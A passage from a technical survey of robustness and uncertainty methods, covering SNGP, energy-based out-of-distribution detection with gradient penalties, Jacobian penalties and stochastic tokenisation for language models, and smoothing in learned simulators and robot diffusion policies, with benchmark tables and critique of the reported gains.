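SNGP's last layer is a Gaussian process, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. Two inputs whose features are a distance r apart have a similarity of e^(−r²/2). Suppose the only training example has a score of 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. At r = 1 from that example, the predicted score is 2.4 and the probability is 0.92. At r = 3, they fall to 0.04 and 0.51. The predicted variance rises from 0 at the example to almost 1 at r = 3, which lowers confidence further. SNGP approximates this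 calculation with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features, so a prediction still takes only one pass through the network.

Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The text task uses BERT, a language model, to recognise 150 kinds of request to a chatbot and to detect requests of other kinds. The figures are AUROC scores:

| Network | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | Chatbot requests |
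|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten standard networks | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.964 |

On images, nearly all the gain came from the Gaussian process. Spectral normalisation made no clear difference, with or without the Gaussian process. On text, spectral normalisation helped in both cases, which is surprising because adding one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. SNGP raised the score for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 only from 0.893 to 0.902. For recognising DNA from 60 bacterial classes absent from training, it raised the score from 0.640 to 0.672, which is still not far above chance.

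Liu and colleagues also combined DUQ's two-sided penalty with their Gaussian-process layer, because DUQ's original output layer is hard to train with many classes. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the combination scored 0.939, lower than the same layer without the penalty (0.964). On CIFAR-100, it had lower accuracy and worse detection than the standard network. They report that the penalty can make training deep residual networks unstable. These results conflict with the large gain van Amersfoort and colleagues found, so the penalty's benefit seems to depend on the output layer and the network.

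### Calibration under shift

A detector only has to rank inputs, so a good detector can still be badly calibrated. In Liu and colleagues' tests, IsoMax+, which classifies by distance to a learned prototype for each class, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than SNGP did (0.918 against 0.902). But on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between IsoMax+'s confidence and its accuracy was 52.5 percentage points.

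The table gives this gap, in percentage points, for clean images and for common corruptions:

| Network | CIFAR-10: clean / corrupted | CIFAR-100: clean / corrupted | ImageNet: clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8 / 15.3 | 10.7 / 25.8 | 3.2 / 10.3 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 2.7 / 15.0 | 11.1 / 26.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 |
| Gaussian process only | 1.7 / 10.0 | 3.4 / 5.9 | 1.7 / 4.9 |
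| SNGP | 1.7 / 9.9 | 3.0 / 6.0 | 1.3 / 4.5 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.1 / 9.2 | 4.1 / 14.6 | 1.7 / 4.7 |
| AugMix | 1.4 / 3.5 | 8.2 / 13.1 | not tested |
| SNGP with AugMix | 0.9 / 2.6 | 4.2 / 6.4 | not tested |

SNGP was much better calibrated than the standard network on corrupted images, but its calibration gap was still almost six times larger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. The Gaussian process again accounts for most of the improvement. AugMix alone improved calibration more than SNGP did on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100. With AugMix, the standard network's score for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 also rose, from 0.893 to 0.923. That benefit may not be general, since some heavily augmented networks were slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs in Krumpl and colleagues' 2026 comparison, described earlier.

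These tests come from SNGP's developers and use synthetic corruptions, so they provide little evidence about calibration in a new domain, where distance can mislead. In the earlier shortcut example, the training inputs were (1, 3) for one class and (−1, −3) for the other, and the new domain changed (1, 3) to (1, −3). The new input is 6 away from its own class but only 2 away from the wrong one, so a distance-based method may be fairly confident in the wrong label.

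A model can also be too cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about the labels outside the training domain, the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss gives every class the same probability. With two classes, its cross-entropy loss is 0.69, compared with 4.6 for a wrong prediction at 99% confidence. But SNGP classified 79% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, so giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% on those images would be badly underconfident, though safe in the worst case.

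### Smoothing the detection score

Instead of relying on distance, one can train a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs, called auxiliary outliers. Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine this with a gradient penalty in a method called GReg. Their main detection score is the energy

S(x) = −ln(sum over classes of e^(fₖ(x))).

The energy is about −10 for class scores of 10, 0 and 0, and about −1.1 if all three are 0. An input counts as familiar if its energy is below a threshold. An existing loss pushes the energy of training images below one target and that of auxiliary outliers above another. GReg adds to this loss the length of the energy's gradient, ∇ₓS(x), so that nearby inputs get similar energies. It applies this penalty only to examples that already meet their target, because keeping the energy flat around examples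 that miss it would preserve the error.

If S has a Lipschitz constant of at most L near a familiar image x and the threshold is γ, no perturbation shorter than (γ − S(x)) / L can make the detector reject the image. This is analogous to the certified radius of a classifier. GReg doesn't certify this radius in practice, because the gradient at x is only an estimate of L. Fixed targets for the energy do prevent the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its scores.

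GReg only reduces sensitivity, whereas DUQ and SNGP are also designed to keep it from falling too low. The auxiliary outliers make too little sensitivity less of a risk for GReg, because the energy loss penalises a network that gives them the same score as familiar images. That protection covers only inputs resembling the outliers. If any class score keeps growing along a ray, as it can in a ReLU network, the energy falls without limit and inputs far enough along the ray are classified as familiar.

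GReg+ adds a step that groups outliers by their features and picks those with the lowest and highest energy from each group. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The familiar ImageNet images come from ten classes, and the auxiliary outliers come from the other 990.

| Method | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | ImageNet subset, DenseNet |
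|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss | 11.3% | 64.4% | 45.2% |
| GReg (adds gradient penalty) | 7.9% | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| Energy loss with chosen outliers | not reported | 31.8% | not reported |
| GReg+ (adds both) | not reported | 30.6% | 35.1% |

The gradient penalty alone helped on both CIFAR datasets. On the ImageNet subset, the model trained with it accepted slightly more unfamiliar images, although the AUROC rose from 0.886 to 0.901. On CIFAR-100, choosing the outliers more carefully halved the error, and adding the penalty removed only another 1.2 points. Smoothing helped more with POEM, another method that selects outliers, reducing the error on CIFAR-100 from 59.3% to 47.9%.

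Training with outliers also lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.2% with the energy loss and to 89.6% with GReg, so the gradient penalty did not lower accuracy further. With GReg+, it fell to 83.1%. Part of that drop may come from the training schedule, because Sharifi and colleagues trained GReg+ from scratch but started GReg from a network already trained on CIFAR-10.

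## Language models, learned simulators and robot policies

Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, and a token cannot change by a small amount. Gradient penalties and noise therefore act on the embeddings, the learned vectors that a language model substitutes for tokens in its first step.

### What a small step means for text

Words that occur in similar contexts often have similar embeddings, even if they are opposites. Suppose "good" lies at (1, 0), "bad" at (0.9, 0.4) and "excellent" at (0.4, 0.8), and a film-review classifier's score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the embeddings. Replacing "good" with "bad" can then change the score by at most about 0.41, although it should reverse the label, while replacing "good" with "excellent" can change the score by up to 1, although the label should stay the same.

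Random noise also rarely turns one word into another. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each number moves the embedding by about 3.2 in total. If two words' embeddings are 1 apart, the noise brings the first closer to the second word than to its own only if it moves it more than 0.5 towards the second, which is ten standard deviations. Almost all noisy embeddings therefore correspond to no text.

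The scale of the embeddings is arbitrary, as with rescaled pixels. Training can enlarge the embeddings and shrink the weights applied to them, which makes the Jacobian smaller and reduces the effect of fixed-size noise without changing any prediction.

### Smoothing a pretrained model

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, penalise both slope and curvature at every layer. Their penalty, JacHess, is

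sum over layers k of λₖ · (‖Jₖ‖_F + sum over sampled i of ‖Hₖ,ᵢ‖_F).

Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k's output with respect to the embeddings, and Hₖ,ᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output's i-th coordinate. The random projections described earlier estimate both terms, and the second term covers only a small random sample of coordinates. Because the penalty needs no labels, the better of two versions alternates between training on labelled text and penalty-only steps on 1,000 unlabelled examples.

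They tested it on GLUE, a set of English tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same. OPT is a family of language models. "Continued pretraining" uses the unlabelled text for ordinary language modelling instead, and "slope only" leaves out the second derivatives. The figures are average scores out of 100:

| Model | No penalty | Continued pretraining | Slope only | Slope and curvature |
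|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 82.6 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.4 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.8 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 89.5 |

The full penalty improved every model more than continued pretraining did, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Most of the benefit came from penalising curvature. The slope penalty alone changed the score by between −0.5 and 1.2 points, though it might have done better if its strength had been tuned separately. Jukić and Šnajder compared such design choices on the same data they used for their final results, which may inflate the gains a little.

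For a test under shift, they trained on one dataset and tested on another with the same task. The unlabelled text also came from the training dataset, so the models saw nothing of the new one. The first pair of datasets contains film reviews, the second asks whether one text answers or implies another, and the third asks whether two texts mean the same:

| Trained on → tested on | OPT 6.7B, without → with penalty | Llama 2, without → with penalty |
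|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 83.2 → 87.9 | 89.2 → 91.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 78.9 → 80.4 | 82.4 → 83.8 |
| RTE → QNLI | 74.2 → 79.5 | 76.8 → 79.6 |
| QNLI → RTE | 79.4 → 81.5 | 83.2 → 85.2 |
| MRPC → QQP | 69.3 → 72.9 | 74.1 → 78.7 |
| QQP → MRPC | 76.4 → 81.0 | 79.0 → 86.1 |

All twelve scores improved. Part of the gain comes from a better model overall, since the penalty also helped when training and test data came from the same dataset. But in seven of the ten cases that allow a comparison, the penalty helped more under shift than when the model was trained on the target dataset. Not every pair is a hard shift, however, since Llama 2 without the penalty scored higher on RTE after training on QNLI (83.2) than after training on RTE (78.1).

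Jukić and Šnajder also replaced up to 20% of the tokens with a marker for an unknown word. This is a useful test because it differs from the tiny embedding changes that the penalty targets. Replacing 20% of the tokens lowered Llama 2's score by 8.2 points without the penalty and 6.6 with it. The penalty reduced the drop from 8.1 to 3.5 points for the small OPT model, but the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model dropped 5.7 points with or without it.

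Calibration also improved on test data from the training distribution. For Llama 2, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Calibration under shift was not measured. With 1,000 unlabelled and 10,000 labelled examples, training is estimated to take about 1.2 times as long.

### Stability against prediction

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, found that a Jacobian penalty made predictions worse. Raju trained small networks from scratch to predict the next token in synthetic sequences, such as sine waves and damped oscillations, with each value rounded to one of 256 tokens. The penalty acted on the Jacobian of the networks' hidden representations with respect to the input embeddings.

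Raju's stability score averages four rank correlations. They measure, for instance, whether the distances between representations keep their order when noise alters some of the values. SmallBERT, a transformer with 3.4 million parameters, gave these results:

| Penalty weight | Stability | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.467 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.474 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.484 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.491 | 1.07 |

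Raju concludes that the trade-off is intrinsic to training on discrete tokens with attention. The results support a trade-off in SmallBERT, but not the general claim. SmallBERT's stability without a penalty was 0.466 ± 0.024, so the largest gain is about the size of that spread. Raju also lists only one random seed for the penalty experiments.

A second network, which combines attention with long convolutions, reached the same stability of 0.491 while its loss rose only from 0.002 to 0.003. If its loss is right, this contradicts the claim, since the network also predicts discrete tokens and uses attention. But the loss seems too low. Over the 512 steps of an oscillator sequence, 0.002 per step adds up to about 1, which is the loss from a single prediction that gives the correct token a probability of 37%. The first few steps alone should add more than that, because the earlier values don't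 yet determine the frequency or the damping. The network may have had access to later values by mistake, in which case its result is little evidence for or against the claim.

Changing SmallBERT's output from a choice of token to a continuous number raised stability to 0.497, more than any penalty did, although the inputs were still tokens. That version minimises squared error, so comparing its loss with those of the other versions doesn't show whether it predicts as well.

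Both papers' results may be right, because their tasks differ. A review classifier can ignore most differences between two texts, but a network that predicts the next value of a sequence needs to respond to many small differences between inputs, which a Jacobian penalty discourages.

### Tests that repeat the training perturbation

Some methods perturb text without changing its meaning. A tokeniser can represent "revolution" as one token or as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", but in standard training it always splits the same text in the same way. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on random splits. Unlike a noisy embedding, a new split always corresponds to real text, and the correct answer cannot change because the text is the same.

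They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After standard training, its accuracy was 94.0% with the usual splits and 64.2% with random ones. When training added at least half as many extra splits as there were tokens, accuracy with the usual splits stayed about the same, and random splits lowered it by at most 0.6 points. They also searched for the split that most favoured a wrong answer. This reduced the standard model's accuracy to 6.1%, while a model trained on random splits still reached 69.6%.

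These tests closely resemble the training, because both re-split the same text. They don't show whether the model handles spelling mistakes, dialects or new topics better. Questions about letters are also unusually sensitive to how words are split. On six sets of general questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without this fine-tuning lost only 1.9 to 7.4 points when words were split randomly.

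Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, add a term to the training loss that keeps embeddings away from unstable arrangements. They treat each embedding as a weighted average of earlier ones plus noise. In one dimension, the noise changes at the rate

m = 1 − a · V

as the embedding changes, where V is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier values and a is learned. Conversely, a small change in the noise moves the embedding by 1/m times as much. With a = 0.2, this factor is 1.25 at V = 1 but 10 at V = 4.5. The added loss is −ln |m|, which rises from 0.22 to 2.3 between these two points and grows without limit as m approaches zero.

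They trained a 27.5-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. Clean perplexity was 15.57 with the term and 15.53 without it. The strongest independent noise on the embeddings multiplied perplexity by 365 with the term and by 776 without it. The strongest drift, which moves all the embeddings in a sequence along one shared direction by random amounts, multiplied perplexity by 273 with the term and by 419 without it.

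These ratios make the benefit look larger than it is. A model that gives each of the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity of 8,192. Under the strongest noise, perplexity was roughly 12,000 without the term and 5,700 with it, so neither model was usable. The noise also had a fixed size. If a is negative, the added term rewards more spread-out embeddings, and larger embeddings make the same noise relatively weaker. Scaling the noise to each model's embeddings would show how much this matters. Both tests also perturb the embeddings, which the term shapes, so the results are closer to a check that the method works as designed than to a test on shifted text.

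### Tests on different text

Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, did test on new kinds of text. In their method, a small network receives random numbers and the text so far, and outputs a perturbation of the embeddings. It trains together with the language model, so the perturbation can depend on the context, and it stays active when the model generates text. They trained three models on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity, for which lower is better, and compares the method with fixed-size random noise on the embeddings:

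| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Stories | Code | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, standard | 145 | 226 | 164 | 602 | 604 |
| OPT, random noise | 150 | 204 | 160 | 464 | 491 |
| OPT, learned perturbation | 129 | 104 | 121 | 289 | 235 |
| Qwen3, standard | 97 | 156 | 120 | 40 | 174 |
| Qwen3, random noise | 95 | 129 | 113 | 27 | 127 |
| Qwen3, learned perturbation | 73 | 99 | 93 | 22 | 117 |
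| GPT-Neo, standard | 78 | 110 | 101 | 55 | 189 |
| GPT-Neo, random noise | 77 | 68 | 102 | 26 | 131 |
| GPT-Neo, learned perturbation | 76 | 66 | 97 | 28 | 127 |

The learned perturbation improved on standard training in every case, with the largest gains on text unlike Wikipedia. For GPT-Neo, however, it did little better than random noise, and slightly worse on code. Cen and colleagues nevertheless write that it had substantially lower perplexity than the alternatives in all settings. The generated text also became less like the training data. On Mauve, which scores the similarity between generated and human text from 0 to 1, Qwen3's score rose from 0.43 to 0.67 on web pages but fell from 0.76 to 0.50 on Wikipedia.

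The gains may partly come from the models forgetting less. Qwen3 had a lower perplexity on code than on Wikipedia after further training only on Wikipedia, so it almost certainly learned code in its original pretraining. Perturbing the embeddings may keep the new training from overwriting that knowledge, which is useful but different from extrapolating to unfamiliar text. Testing the models before the WikiText-2 training would help separate the two explanations.

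In an ablation on German text, perturbing the embeddings only during generation did much worse than the full method. Perturbing them only during training came much closer, so most of the benefit comes from the training perturbations.

### Errors that feed back

A robot's actions affect its later inputs, unlike a classifier's predictions. A small error can therefore take the robot to a state slightly outside its training data, where its next error may be larger. Errors can grow in the same way in a learned simulator, as in the oil-reservoir example.

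Making a policy (the rule that chooses actions) smoother doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a robot should stay at position 0, and its position x changes by

next x = 1.2x + u,

where u is the action. Without any action, a deviation grows by 20% per step. The policy u = −0.7x halves the deviation at every step. The flatter policy u = −0.1x lets it grow by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. Stability depends on the slope of the robot and policy together, and here a steeper policy makes that slope smaller.

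### Smoothing the simulator or the choice of action

Sonigra and Kumar (2026), in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, smooth part of a learned simulator. They start from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a compact model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. DreamerV3 describes the current situation with 32 variables, each with 16 possible values. One part of the model infers the probabilities of these values from the model's memory and the current observation, while another predicts them from memory alone.

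The penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the inferred probabilities, averaged over the 32 variables. It limits how fast these probabilities change with the agent's memory and the observation, not how fast the real or imagined motion changes. It smooths predictions only indirectly, because training pulls them towards the inferred probabilities. The penalty's weight starts at 0.5 and decreases during training.

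Sonigra and Kumar tested the agent on 18 simulated tasks, such as running, balancing and reaching. After one million steps, the penalty raised the score by 17.7% on average when the agent observed joint positions and similar measurements. Much of this gain came from a hopping task, where the average score rose by 141%, from 82 to 197, although standard training varied widely between runs. Excluding that task reduces the average gain to 10.4% overall, and from 34.6% to 13.3% among the six more complex movement tasks. Gains were smaller when the agent observed images, and training took roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as long.

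Each agent was trained and tested in the same environment, so the results show faster learning from limited experience, but not what happens if the robot becomes heavier or the floor more slippery. The agent reaches new states as its policy improves, but it keeps training on them. Sonigra and Kumar also warn that the penalty may work less well in environments with abrupt changes.

*Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) smooths the process a policy uses to generate an action. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and removes noise in many small steps, taking the robot's current state into account. Errors in these steps can accumulate, but a contractive process shrinks them by pulling nearby candidate actions together.

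Let J be the Jacobian, with respect to the action, of the rate at which the action changes during this process. Two nearby candidates move closer together if every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ is negative. Training can change J only through the network that predicts the noise, so the method penalises the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix for that network. Unlike an ordinary gradient penalty, this penalty depends on the sign of the slope. The ordinary penalty would push the slope of a rate such as −5a towards zero, even though that rate is strongly contractive.

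Too much contraction can remove useful choices. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, some neighbouring candidates must move apart to produce both actions. Abyaneh and colleagues therefore limit the strength of the penalty. Contraction applies only at a fixed state, so a slight change in the robot's position can still change the chosen action abruptly. Abyaneh and colleagues leave this sensitivity to future work.

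On 14 simulated datasets, the average score was 65.7, compared with 61.2 for the underlying method. On eight robot-arm settings, average success rose from 88% to 90% with one network design and from 64% to 78% with another. The penalty's strength was chosen based on performance, which may inflate these gains somewhat.

They also trained on only 10% of the data and found a clearer advantage than with the full datasets. This tests learning from less data, since every policy was still evaluated in the environment its training data came from. A physical robot arm solved three of four tasks and succeeded more often than with the standard version, but it learned from demonstrations on real hardware, so this was not a transfer from simulation. With 20 attempts per task, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.
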